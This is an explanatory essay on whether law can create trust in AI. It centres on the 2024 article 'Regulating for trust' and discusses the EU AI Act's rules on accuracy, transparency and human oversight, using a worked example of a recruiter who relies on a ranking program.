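# Can law establish trust in artificial intelligence? The article by Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux and coauthors

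## The article and the policy assumption it tests

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often cite trust as a reason. They expect people to trust the technology once good rules govern it, and to use it once they trust it. In *Regulating for trust: Can law establish trust in artificial intelligence?* (2024), Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux, Clement Guitton, Simon Mayer and Christoph Lutz test the first expectation, that good rules lead people to trust AI.

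Tamò-Larrieux is a legal scholar, Mayer a computer scientist, and Lutz a researcher of digital communication, while Guitton has written on the politics of cybersecurity. The journal *Regulation & Governance* published *Regulating for trust* online on 30 November 2023 and in print in the third issue of 2024. The article notes that the phrase "trustworthy AI" appears throughout political and regulatory debate, and it examines the premise that the right regulatory strategy can shape trust in AI. It draws on broader research into how people come to trust automated systems to build a framework of 16 factors. It concludes that the premise holds with qualifications, since law can influence some of the factors much better than others. This account of the argument is based on the article's abstract and the authors' related work.

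### Trust and trustworthiness

The question is easy to misread because researchers distinguish two things that people conflate in everyday speech. The definitions below come from the wider literature.

Trust is a person's positive expectation that another party, or a system, will do what the person needs, when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) uses the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of how trust differs from mere reliance. On this account, a patient who trusts her doctor to keep a secret believes that the doctor is committed to keeping it, and relies on him to honour that commitment. Ferrario applies this to machines by treating requirements such as accuracy, robustness and fairness as the system's commitments, which its documentation must specify.

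Trust is a state of mind, while trustworthiness means the qualities that make a party or system deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Computer scientists have long had a similar notion. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) quotes Brian Randell's definition, under which a computer system is trustworthy if people can justifiably rely on the service it delivers.

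Trust is warranted when it matches how trustworthy its object is. The law professor Orly Lobel similarly argues that policy should seek the right amount and kind of trust in AI (Lobel, 2023, in *Behavioral Law & Policy of AI Trust*). Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a system can do. Distrust is a confident negative expectation, which someone may form after a system fails them. It differs from the absence of trust in someone who has never used the system and has no view of it yet.

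Take a program that ranks job applicants, and a recruiter who has to decide how far to follow its ranking. There are four possibilities.

| | The recruiter trusts the program | The recruiter does not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| **The program is trustworthy** | She follows a sound ranking (warranted trust) | She sorts the applications by hand and loses the benefit |
| **The program is not trustworthy** | She follows a ranking that marks down good applicants (overtrust) | She ignores a bad ranking, and is right to |

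Suppose a law requires the maker to test the program for bias and repair its training data. The program moves from the bottom row to the top. But the recruiter hasn't read the test reports, and if last year's version embarrassed her, she keeps sorting by hand. The law has improved the program without changing her trust in it. Now suppose the law instead lets the maker put an official seal on the program in return for filling in a form. The recruiter trusts the program because of the seal, so she moves from the right-hand column to the left, but the program hasn't changed. Everybody gains if it was already good, but if it was bad, she now harms applicants by following a ranking she used to ignore.

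Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. Trust comes in degrees, and a program that ranks accountants well may rank nurses badly, so the recruiter can go from warranted trust to overtrust by advertising a different job. Trustworthiness also has several parts, and one can decline while another improves or stays the same. Ferrario describes a hospital whose system sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it every night. Its accuracy holds steady, but its explanations for its decisions become useless to the clinicians, and some of them stop trusting it. They are wrong to do so if accuracy is the only measure, but if the system's commitments included useful explanations, they have noticed a real decline.

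### Why policymakers expect rules to build trust

People avoid technology they do not trust, and so miss its potential benefits. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) says of AI that "trustworthiness is also a prerequisite for its uptake." Yet hardly anyone can check an AI system personally. A patient cannot audit a diagnostic program, just as a passenger cannot inspect an aircraft's wiring. Passengers still board, presumably because they assume someone competent has inspected it. Rules backed by inspections could give people similar confidence in AI.

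They could also give the public, including people who know nothing about machine learning, a mark to look for. Urquhart and colleagues point out that the EU's 2021 draft law required providers of high-risk systems to put the CE mark, the sign of conformity familiar from European toys and appliances, on the packaging and documents before sale.

Careful companies have an interest in such rules too. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, warned in its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* that accidents and misuse could undermine the trust on which the industry depends. If one firm's scandal makes people wary of its competitors' products, good behaviour alone cannot protect a firm, but a rule that binds every firm might. The European Commission also argued for a single European law on the grounds that separate national initiatives could weaken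 citizens' trust and leave businesses uncertain of their legal position. Urquhart and colleagues find that the EU's 2016 data protection regulation already had the same aim, as its drafters wanted consumers to have confidence in the digital economy.

If all this holds, protection and uptake rise together, which would appeal to a legislature that wants both, and safety rules cost the industry less than they seem to because they also bring in customers. This requires that the rules make systems better, that people notice the improvement and believe in it, and that the belief changes what they do. The last step can fail even where the others hold, because an employee may have to use a system her firm has installed whether she trusts it or not. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues concentrate on the step from rules to trust, which is mostly taken for granted in the policy documents.

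### From the 2019 guidelines to the AI Act

In Europe the authors trace the effort back to a group of independent experts whom the Commission had appointed. This High-Level Expert Group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented its final text on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and a system should meet seven requirements before anyone calls it trustworthy:

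- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions and can supervise the system.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is secure, accurate and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the data are of good quality, and only those with a legitimate claim have access to them.
- **Transparency:** people know that they are dealing with an AI system, can get an explanation suited to them, and know what the system can and cannot do.
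- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all, including people with disabilities.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** its benefits extend to future generations, and its makers consider its effects on the environment and on society.
- **Accountability:** auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

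Nearly all of these requirements concern the system and the organisation behind it. A program could meet most of them without its users knowing. Transparency relates most closely to what users think, but it could increase or reduce their trust, since a person who learns a system's limitations may well trust it less. The experts later turned the requirements into a checklist for developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) to assess themselves. They published the final version in July 2020, after a trial from June to December 2019.

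The guidelines had described what makes a system deserve trust. In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission also made public confidence a goal of regulation. It proposed a regulatory framework that would create an "ecosystem of trust", called this a policy objective in itself, and said that it should give citizens the confidence to take up AI. The Commission kept this language in its 2021 proposal for a law. Urquhart and colleagues quote the proposal's explanatory memorandum, which refers to developing AI in ways that respect people's rights "and earn their trust".

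The result was the EU AI Act of 2024, which sets duties according to the risk of a system's use. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer argue elsewhere that distrust of AI may have helped to bring it about. The Act's purpose, under Article 1, is to make the internal market work better, widen the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and strongly protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The legislators listed the experts' seven principles in recital 27, describing them as non-binding, and wrote in recital 7 that the rules for high-risk systems should take the experts' guidelines into account.

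Article 1 refers to trustworthy systems and to their uptake by the public, but not to trust, the state of mind that is supposed to connect the two. Urquhart and colleagues, writing about the proposal, argue that trustworthiness in this law comes down to risk management: providers must take certain steps to control certain risks, and the law rather than anyone's opinion settles what counts as trustworthy. A court can decide whether a provider has taken those steps, but psychologists and survey researchers have to find out whether anybody trusts the system afterwards. In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis complains that both scholars and policymakers still understand too little of what "trustworthy AI" implies, and part of the reason seems to be that they treat these two questions as one.

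Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues name two initiatives outside the EU that rest on the same premise, both only about a month old when the article appeared. President Biden signed the US executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. In the Bletchley Declaration, made at a summit in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. The declaration is a political statement that creates no legal duties, which leaves the AI Act as the only one of the three that now binds companies.

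### What the AI Act requires in December 2026

The Act sorts AI systems into four categories of risk. It bans practices in the highest category, such as scoring people by their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Providers may sell high-risk systems, the next category, only under strict requirements. Providers of some lower-risk systems have transparency duties, such as making clear to a chatbot's users that they are talking to a machine. Most AI software falls into the last category and faces few or no special duties. A separate set of rules covers general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products.

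A system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or it may serve a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, in areas such as education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and border control. Examples include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, test and document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. They must show that the system conforms before they sell it, and monitor it afterwards. Ferrario explains that a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

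These are the rules that most directly make a system deserve trust, and they do not apply yet. Under the original timetable the duties for the listed uses would have begun in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them. Its drafters explain that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a few days before the old deadline. It left the Act's statement of purpose as it was. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

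| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, and the duty to promote AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the duties already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for older generators of synthetic content |
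| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The amendment also softened the rule on AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. Companies used to have to ensure a sufficient level of it, but now they have to take measures that support its development. The European Parliament and Council state that nobody has to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This is one of the few duties in the Act that concern how users think, so the change affects trust more than its modest wording suggests.

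Little has changed so far for the recruiter and her ranking program. The maker does not have to meet the high-risk requirements before December 2027, and a program already on the market by then is exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

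## Which influences on trust the law can reach

Lawmakers cannot regulate a single factor, such as accuracy, and expect trust in AI to follow. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues analyse 16 factors that affect one another as well as trust, so they treat each one separately and ask how far regulation can change it.

According to Tamò-Larrieux and coauthors, rules on which types of task AI may perform, for example, are more likely to influence trust, while measures that raise awareness of complacency and automation bias have a more limited influence. Complacency is reduced vigilance over a system that still needs watching. Automation bias is the tendency to think a technology more capable than it is and to follow its output too readily. A task rule might raise or lower trust, while an awareness measure is usually meant to lower trust that has grown too high.

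Task rules and awareness measures may differ because a task rule changes the situation in which people use a system, while an awareness measure tries to change a mental habit. This is an interpretation and may not match the article's own reasoning. If a legislature forbids software to reject job applicants on its own, recruiters get only recommendations from the software, even if they have never heard of the law, and an inspector can check from outside whether firms comply. If the legislature instead requires a warning about automation bias, the warning has to reach the recruiter, and she has to remember it at the fortieth application of the afternoon. Even then, she can't tell from the warning which recommendation is wrong, and she can sincerely agree with it without changing how she works.

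The effects of task rules and awareness measures partly overlap. People also draw conclusions from task rules, so a recruiter who knows that dangerous uses are illegal may decide that anything still on sale must be safe. An awareness measure can also change the situation if the maker builds it into the software, for instance by having the recruiter record her own judgement before the ranking appears.

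### What researchers have found about trust in automation

Other studies of trust in automation, a field that developed around autopilots and factory machinery, give examples of such factors, although the list below is not the article's own. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021), whose coauthors include Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux, sets out a research agenda following a workshop at a robotics conference. It begins with performance, since people tend to trust a system that is reliable, valid and robust. It adds the user's expertise and personality, the surroundings and culture, the system's purpose, and its operator's intentions.

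The law can affect some influences on trust far more easily than others. Safety rules can improve performance, and a training duty can add expertise, but no statute will make a suspicious person trusting. The law can't control operators' intentions either, though penalties and liability can give operators reasons to behave well. Aroyo and colleagues suggest that liability can itself build trust, because victims obtain redress and companies know when they might have to pay. They add that researchers still need to find out whether liability makes companies more careful.

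Human-likeness is harder to regulate because it can either raise or lower trust. People may trust a robot that looks and sounds human more readily than they would trust a vacuum cleaner. Yet Aroyo and colleagues point out that a human-like machine may also seem fallible, as humans are, which could weaken people's faith in its objectivity. A rule against human-like design might therefore remove one cause of overtrust while strengthening another, the belief that machines are objective.

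*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) estimates the strength of some of these influences by pooling 164 comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. Across all factors, the average difference in trust was 0.48 standard deviations and the average correlation was 0.34, both medium effects.

| Kind of factor | Average difference in trust (standard deviations) | Average correlation with trust |
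|---|---|---|
| Automation-related | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Human-related | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Environmental | Too few studies | Too few studies |

The system's own features matter by both measures, which is encouraging for efforts to build trust through safety rules. The figures for human factors are harder to interpret. These factors look almost as important as the system's features in the comparisons but much less important in the correlations, perhaps because the two sets of studies covered different traits. If the type of task counts as part of the environment, the gap in the last row is a problem for the claim about task rules, because that claim concerns the influences that researchers had measured least by 2016.

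A law's effect on trust through any one factor depends on how far the law shifts the factor and how far the factor then shifts trust. The meta-analysis measures only the second. Personality could have a large effect on trust and still be useless to a regulator. A factor with a modest effect could matter a good deal if the law controls it completely, as it does whether a product may be sold.

Another review, *Trust in automation*, covers 127 experiments reported between 2002 and mid-2013 and sorts trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust varies with the circumstances, and learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system. The law can do little about dispositional trust. It can change circumstances directly, but learned trust changes only as people use a system or find out about it, and they may draw the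 wrong conclusions.

### A recruiter who catches one error in ten

For example, suppose the recruiter's program ranks 100 applications and gets 10 wrong, placing suitable people too low for an interview or unsuitable people high enough for one. The recruiter reviews the ranking and corrects one error but leaves the other nine uncorrected.

As far as she can tell, the program was wrong once in 100 cases. She reasonably concludes from watching it work that it is 99% accurate, when it is 90% accurate. Aroyo and colleagues explain that people often start with positive expectations of an automated system and adjust them when it makes mistakes. Overtrust sets in when they do not notice the mistakes, or notice them and fail to adjust. The recruiter adjusted her expectations only for the one error she noticed.

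An applicant whom the program wrongly ranked low sees only his rejection, not the ranking or the other 99 applications, so he can't estimate how often the program errs. Any trust he has in the process rests on what he thinks of the employer and the rules that bind it. Aroyo and colleagues use the term institution-based trust for the belief that the conditions for a good outcome are in place. They suggest that people who doubt their country's healthcare may also doubt its healthcare robots.

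### What the AI Act could change

**Article 5** comes closest to the paper's example of a rule on types of task, since it bans some uses outright. It doesn't ban ranking job applicants, but it does limit what features the maker can add. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, nobody may use AI to infer people's emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. A maker therefore couldn't sell the employer a feature that reads its employees' enthusiasm from their faces. A ranking that penalised applicants for years of unrelated private behaviour might fall under the ban on social scoring. Banning a feature prevents the recruiter from overtrusting it, because she never gets to use it. The ban also protects an applicant who has never heard of it, but it doesn't affect his trust.

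**Article 6** decides which systems are high-risk. Hiring is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, but the European Commission's online text of Article 6 has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as some that only do preparatory work. The exception never covers profiling, which a program that scores people on their CVs almost certainly does, even if its maker describes the ranking as preparation for the recruiter's decision. Article 6 makes the stricter articles apply but does not itself improve the program. The "high-risk" label could raise or lower trust. The recruiter might take it as a reason to be careful, or she might feel reassured that the program has had to pass strict checks. An applicant who saw the label without an explanation might be alarmed.

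Article 15 affects the program most directly. It requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", without giving a number, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Suppose the maker responds by halving the errors to 5 in 100. If the recruiter still catches one error in ten, she now sees one error in every 200 applications. She believes the program is 99.5% accurate, but it is 95% accurate. The gap has shrunk from nine percentage points to four and a half, so her trust is better warranted, although the law hasn't changed how she thinks.

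She may also watch less closely as errors become rarer, and such interactions between factors complicate any forecast. The applicants in this example still gain, because even if she stops checking altogether, five wrong decisions go through instead of nine. But they cannot see the improvement, so there is no reason to expect their trust to grow.

Her trust can make the program worse. If it keeps learning from her decisions, the nine errors she let through will count as correct answers. Article 15 also requires makers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later ones.

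How much accuracy is "appropriate" will depend partly on technical standards that have been delayed. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

**Article 13** requires the maker to tell the employer, in the instructions, what accuracy it found in testing, which known circumstances could reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. This could help the recruiter more than a general warning about bias, because she can compare an accuracy figure with her own experience. If she reads that the program is 90% accurate and remembers correcting one case in 100, she can work out that she probably missed about nine errors.

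But she has to see the maker's test figure first. The instructions must be comprehensible to the deployer, which is her employer, and they may well stay with whoever bought the software. The figure also may not hold for the people who apply to this firm.

The applicant is not entitled to these instructions. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes that under Article 26 the employer must tell people when it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them. So he learns that a program took part, but not that it gets one case in ten wrong. If he had assumed that a person read his CV with care, the notice could well lower his trust, and he would have no way to judge whether it should.

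**Article 14** is about the recruiter herself, who must be able to oversee the program effectively, including by disregarding or reversing its output. Under the European Commission's text, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the maker must also supply the system so that its overseers can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output (automation bias). That clause does not require anyone to show that the tendency has become weaker.

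Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt it places the duty on the right party. The causes of automation bias include tiredness, workload, task complexity, training and interface design. The maker controls the interface and the instructions, while the employer decides whether the recruiter gets 30 applications a day or 300. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support. It does not mention automation bias, although Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that employers have a duty regarding it too.

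Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that makers will treat Article 14 as a duty to notify. A paragraph in the manual would then be enough, and it would probably have no more than the limited influence that Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues describe. Laux and Ruschemeier favour a stricter reading. They argue that because Article 14 demands effective oversight, the measures must actually make automation bias less likely. They point to proposals for reducing bias in American courts, such as reminders within the software, a slower pace of decisions and simpler tasks. Most of these change the recruiter's working conditions, so on the stricter reading Article 14 would do much more than raise awareness. The choice between the two readings probably matters more for the recruiter's trust than anything else in Article 14.

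The measures could also make her too suspicious of the program. Suppose she catches three errors instead of one, leaving seven, but also reverses four sound recommendations. She would then make 11 wrong decisions, more than the nine she began with and more than if she had followed the program blindly. Laux and Ruschemeier warn of this overcorrection and note that makers may have an incentive to encourage it, since the Act names only the opposite fault, automation bias. Psychologists call this attitude algorithm aversion. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a cause of disuse, the refusal to use automation, and classes automation bias as misuse.

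Regulators would struggle to tell which of these had happened, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision rarely proves bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might use time stamps to see how long a reviewer spent on each case. The number of errors is also open to dispute, although in the invented example ten rankings are simply assumed to be wrong. In a hiring case that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, the program's maker treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the most successful group's. Three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the program fails its maker's test. The employer may still consider the outcome fair, and a court applying EU discrimination law need not adopt the maker's threshold.

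Much of what Article 14 achieves will therefore depend on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the recruiter received a warning about automation bias, but only an experiment could show whether she now catches more than one error in ten.

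## Whether trust should be a goal of regulation

Three of the four authors of *Regulating for trust* went on to judge the pursuit of trustworthy AI more harshly. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer (2024), in *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union*, argue that distrust put AI on the EU's political agenda, and that a regulator who acts out of distrust tends to make a mistake: trying to make the technology trustworthy. They divide the regulation of a new technology into five phases:

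1. Laissez-faire: the technology appears and spreads, and nobody makes special rules for it.
2. Awareness: people notice its effects, and authorities start to apply existing law to it.
3. Politicisation: politicians decide that it poses new risks and needs new rules.
4. Regulation: legislators draft the rules while lobbying builds to a peak.
5. Cool-off: authorities apply and enforce the rules.

Guitton and colleagues focus on the step from awareness to politicisation, because an issue that politicians have taken up rarely returns to laissez-faire. They find little sign of this step for AI before 2016. In March of that year, a program from Google's DeepMind beat a champion at the board game Go, years before experts had expected, and Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours of offensive tweets. In October 2017, the EU's heads of government asked the Commission to act. The word "trust"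 appears seven times in the 19 pages of the Commission's 2018 strategy and 145 times in the 41 pages of the expert group's 2019 guidelines. Guitton and colleagues reason that if trust has to be built, distrust is probably present.

The word count is weak evidence. A search for "trust" also finds "trustworthy", and the guidelines were about trustworthy AI, so a high number was almost inevitable. The guidelines also appeared well after politicians had taken up the subject. A government might want to build trust among people who have no opinion yet, and Guitton and colleagues themselves distinguish having no opinion from distrust. The same EU documents also suggest a fear of falling behind the United States and China, a motive the article acknowledges.

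### The comparison with self-checkouts

According to Guitton and colleagues, genetically modified crops, online disinformation and early aviation all became political issues amid distrust. To test whether distrust was a cause, they looked for a technology that people did not distrust and politicians ignored, and chose the supermarket self-checkout. Like AI, it automates human work, has roots in the 1960s and took off after 2010. It might encourage theft, let minors buy alcohol or lead to false accusations against shoppers, and the EU has the power to legislate on safety, health and consumer protection. Yet Guitton and colleagues found no calls in the EU for special rules, and no clear distrust either, since use was growing and studies reported satisfied customers.

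This fits their theory, but it fits others too. A faulty self-checkout might overcharge a shopper, but a faulty AI system can wrongly deny someone a job or a loan, so legislators might regulate only AI even if the public distrusted both equally. It's also unclear that shoppers do trust self-checkouts. Shops install them to save on staff, and a shopper facing one open till and a long queue may use a machine she dislikes. The article cites a BBC piece on their spread called "The unpopular rise of self-checkouts".

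The timing of the crops case is also a problem. The EU adopted its first directive on genetically modified organisms in April 1990, but the distrust of American companies that the article describes dates from the mid-1990s. That distrust may help explain why the directive grew from 14 pages to 38 in its 2001 version, but it can't explain why the EU began legislating.

The argument also risks being circular. Guitton and colleagues write that regulators who seek rules before anyone has studied the risks show their distrust by doing so. If wanting to regulate counts as evidence of distrust, then distrust will seem to precede every regulation, and self-checkouts will seem free of distrust because nobody regulated them.

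The authors claim only that distrust makes politicisation more likely. They say that other causes can also produce politicisation and that distrust needs other factors alongside it, although one of their tables lists distrust as sufficient. Distrust plausibly contributed to the AI Act, but a single comparison cannot show how much.

### Whether the focus on trustworthy AI is misguided

Guitton and colleagues accept that a law that began in distrust could still be a good law, but they warn that distrust can blind lawmakers to a technology's benefits and deepen social divisions. They think the biggest problem is that distrust leads to a focus on making the technology trustworthy. They call this focus misguided because so many connected factors shape trust that it is "impossible to try to influence any single one of them", and they think the resources could do more good elsewhere. They cite *Regulating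 for trust* in support.

But the abstract of *Regulating for trust* makes the milder claim that some strategies, such as task rules, are more likely to influence trust than others. Taken literally, the two statements conflict, since a ban on reading employees' emotions plainly changes what AI does at work. They agree if "impossible" means that no law can change one factor without changing others. Lawmakers could then influence trust but not set it at a chosen level, and they would still have reason to prefer task rules to awareness campaigns. This is probably the best reading, because the 2024 article also recommends matching the policy to the source of distrust, which would be pointless if policy had no influence.

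Even so, the argument has a gap. "Can law establish trust in artificial intelligence?" criticises the effort to make AI trustworthy because trust is hard to influence, but fewer errors in the recruiter's program would help applicants even if nobody trusted it more. The difficulty of influencing trust is a much stronger objection to a law that depends on winning people's confidence than to ordinary safety rules.

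### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, raise a separate objection to how the EU understands trustworthiness. They found that the Commission's 2021 proposal equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal banned systems whose risks were "unacceptable" and allowed high-risk systems onto the market if the remaining risks were "acceptable".

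The proposal left it mostly to the developer, who wants to sell the system, to decide what is acceptable. It defined roles for providers, users and distributors, but none for the people a system makes decisions about. Laux and colleagues also doubt that anyone can sensibly label a complex system trustworthy before it goes on sale. In their view, an organisation has to keep earning that label through controls, communication and accountability. The final Act partly addresses this concern by imposing duties after sale.

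Laux and colleagues also accuse the EU of overstating what the law can do. They searched for research on trust in AI in public institutions, found 541 papers and kept 71. Of these, 33 were empirical, and none of those covered EU citizens. The findings varied with the service. In Japan, people trusted government chatbots less on parental support than on sorting waste, yet the proposed AI Act treated neither use as high-risk. A general law on AI can hardly account for such differences, and Laux and colleagues conclude that the Act would probably not create trust in public-sector AI by itself.

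Some efforts to earn trust backfire. Britain's mandatory annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments seem only to have increased public mistrust of scientists. People may be owed information that makes them less trusting, so Laux and colleagues don't conclude that transparency is a mistake.

Conversely, people can trust a safeguard that does very little. Laux and colleagues warn that people may trust a system more because a human is involved, even if that person hardly affects the outcome. An employer could truthfully advertise that a recruiter reviews every ranking, even if the recruiter catches only one error in ten. Gulati (2026) similarly argues in *Earned, Not Manufactured* that chatbots' human-like cues and users' own biases can create trust whether or not the product meets any standard.

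People who cannot judge a system themselves have to trust whoever checks it. But under the proposed AI Act, developers paid outside assessors and seemed free to choose them, which gave assessors a reason to be lenient. Laux and colleagues add that if people's trust in institutions determines which risks they accept, people must trust the AI Act before it can create trust in AI.

Bareis doubts that the EU's phrase "trustworthy AI" has any settled meaning and calls it an "empty signifier", an expression that each group can fill with its own hopes. Industry can read it as a call for robust products, while ethicists and lawyers can read it as a promise about ethics and the law. Bareis finds no definition of trust in the EU's framework and describes its reasoning as slightly circular, since it treats the rules as trustworthy because they come from the EU. Laux and colleagues seem closer to the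 text of the proposal, under which providers may sell what is judged "acceptable", but Bareis better explains why groups with opposed interests could all support the slogan.

This vagueness can lead to distrust. According to Bareis, industry lobbyists had by far the most meetings with the Commission about the Act in 2023, and people who suspect that the rules favour powerful companies may come to distrust the regulator as well as the technology. Bareis still considers it worthwhile to connect trust and AI, but wants politicians to be open about trade-offs, such as the accuracy a system may lose when it has to be explainable.

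### Lobel's case for building trust

Lobel (2023), in *The Law of AI for Good*, argues that governments should check what AI systems can do and openly build public trust in the most promising ones. She complains that legislators ask whether AI makes mistakes, when they should ask whether it makes more of them than people do. The recruiter's program gets 10 applications in 100 wrong. If she would get 15 wrong without it, her refusal to use it leads to five more wrong decisions.

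Lobel sees errors in both directions, which she calls algorithmic aversion and algorithmic adoration. As an example of aversion, she cites an experiment in which radiologists rated the same diagnostic advice on chest X-rays lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, although humans had produced all of it. She infers that laws requiring companies to disclose their use of AI may create aversion. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) adds that the impulse to require a human in the loop grows with the stakes, despite significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. She thinks the law should, under certain conditions, consider a right to an automated decision.

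Laux and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that people are systematically averse to algorithms. In one study they reviewed, respondents gave more weight to advice from algorithms than from human experts. In another, Americans trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones.

Lobel also calls aversion "irrational", which is harder to defend. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* lists several causes, including ignorance of why algorithms perform well, a desire for agency and a moral objection to being judged by a machine. Education could correct the ignorance, but a desire for agency is not a factual mistake. An applicant may accept that the program is more accurate and still want a person to read his CV. The radiologists may have had a reason too, since a doctor who is unsure about advice might sensibly consider its source, particularly if earlier AI tools had proved unreliable.

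Disclosure has purposes besides trust. An applicant who doesn't know that a program ranked him can't challenge the ranking. If the aim were to maximise trust, the state would have a reason not to tell him. Lobel wants trust to be accurate, so she doesn't have to accept that conclusion. But to argue against disclosure, she then has to show that it makes people's beliefs less accurate, not just less favourable.

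Lobel's main remedy is education, with digital literacy as a national strategy. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues expect awareness measures to have limited influence. If they are right, the half of Lobel's programme that deals with adoration is less likely to work. *Beyond Digital Pessimism* (2026) agrees with Lobel that EU law concentrates too much on avoiding harm and should actively build trust. However, it proposes doing so through duties on companies, including confidentiality and loyalty to their customers, which would also protect people who never learn how the technology works.

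### Rules, trust and vigilance

Regulation can be compatible with trust. Rangoni, Levi-Faur and Verhoest (2026), in *Regulation and Trust*, distinguish five relationships between the two: decoupled, substitutive, undermining, complementary and reinforcing. These differ in how strongly regulation and trust interact and whether they conflict or cooperate. In the recruiter's case, a right to compensation might let her employer buy the program without trusting its maker, so law would substitute for trust. Inspections might instead give the employer a good reason to trust the maker. But if a maker that used to share its test results voluntarily started disclosing only what the law requires, the rules would have undermined trust.

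Rangoni and colleagues' article introduces a collection of studies that find that regulation and trust often complement or even reinforce each other, although the relationship can change over time. This is evidence against any general claim that regulating for trust is futile. It doesn't show which relationship the AI Act will produce, because the article's framework is about regulation in general.

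Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, does apply the idea to AI. He wants regulators to reduce both undertrust and overtrust, and to aim for "watchful trust", which is trust tempered by vigilance. He argues from two imagined histories. The first changes an event of 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a satellite warning of five American missiles as a false alarm. In Maggetti's version, an AI system with the power to retaliate takes Petrov's place and starts a launch sequence. In the second, a purely advisory AI system gives accurate warnings in the Chernobyl control room in 1986, and the operators silence it. He concludes that humans should have the last word when a false alarm would do more harm than a missed danger, and that the machine may need it when a missed danger would do more harm.

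The stories illustrate this rule but hardly test it, because Maggetti decided in advance what each machine could do. He checked whether the stories were plausible by asking three chatbots a one-line question about each, but the chatbots had probably learned from the same published accounts of both events. The rule is also harder to apply to hiring. An employer may lose little by overlooking a good applicant if other good ones remain, but the applicant loses the job, so the two will disagree about which error is worse.

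His safeguards, however, have the practical advantage that they don't depend on how operators feel about the machine. For example, a rule can require independent radar to confirm an alarm. Maggetti treats trust mainly as behaviour, which regulators can observe much more easily than belief. He suggests periodic "trust audits" to check whether people rely on systems to the right degree.

Vigilance may also do harm. Verhoest, Maggetti and colleagues (2025), in *How trust matters for the performance and legitimacy of regulatory regimes*, found that high levels of watchfulness harmed a regime's legitimacy, while high trust combined with low distrust supported it. However, *Trust AI regulation* (2025) offers a theoretical reason to value wary users. In its game-theory model, users who trust AI only when regulators are effective bring about effective regulation, and with it trustworthy AI, as long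 as regulating doesn't cost too much. A campaign that persuaded users to trust AI whether or not regulators were effective would remove this pressure for effective regulation.

### Where the authors disagree

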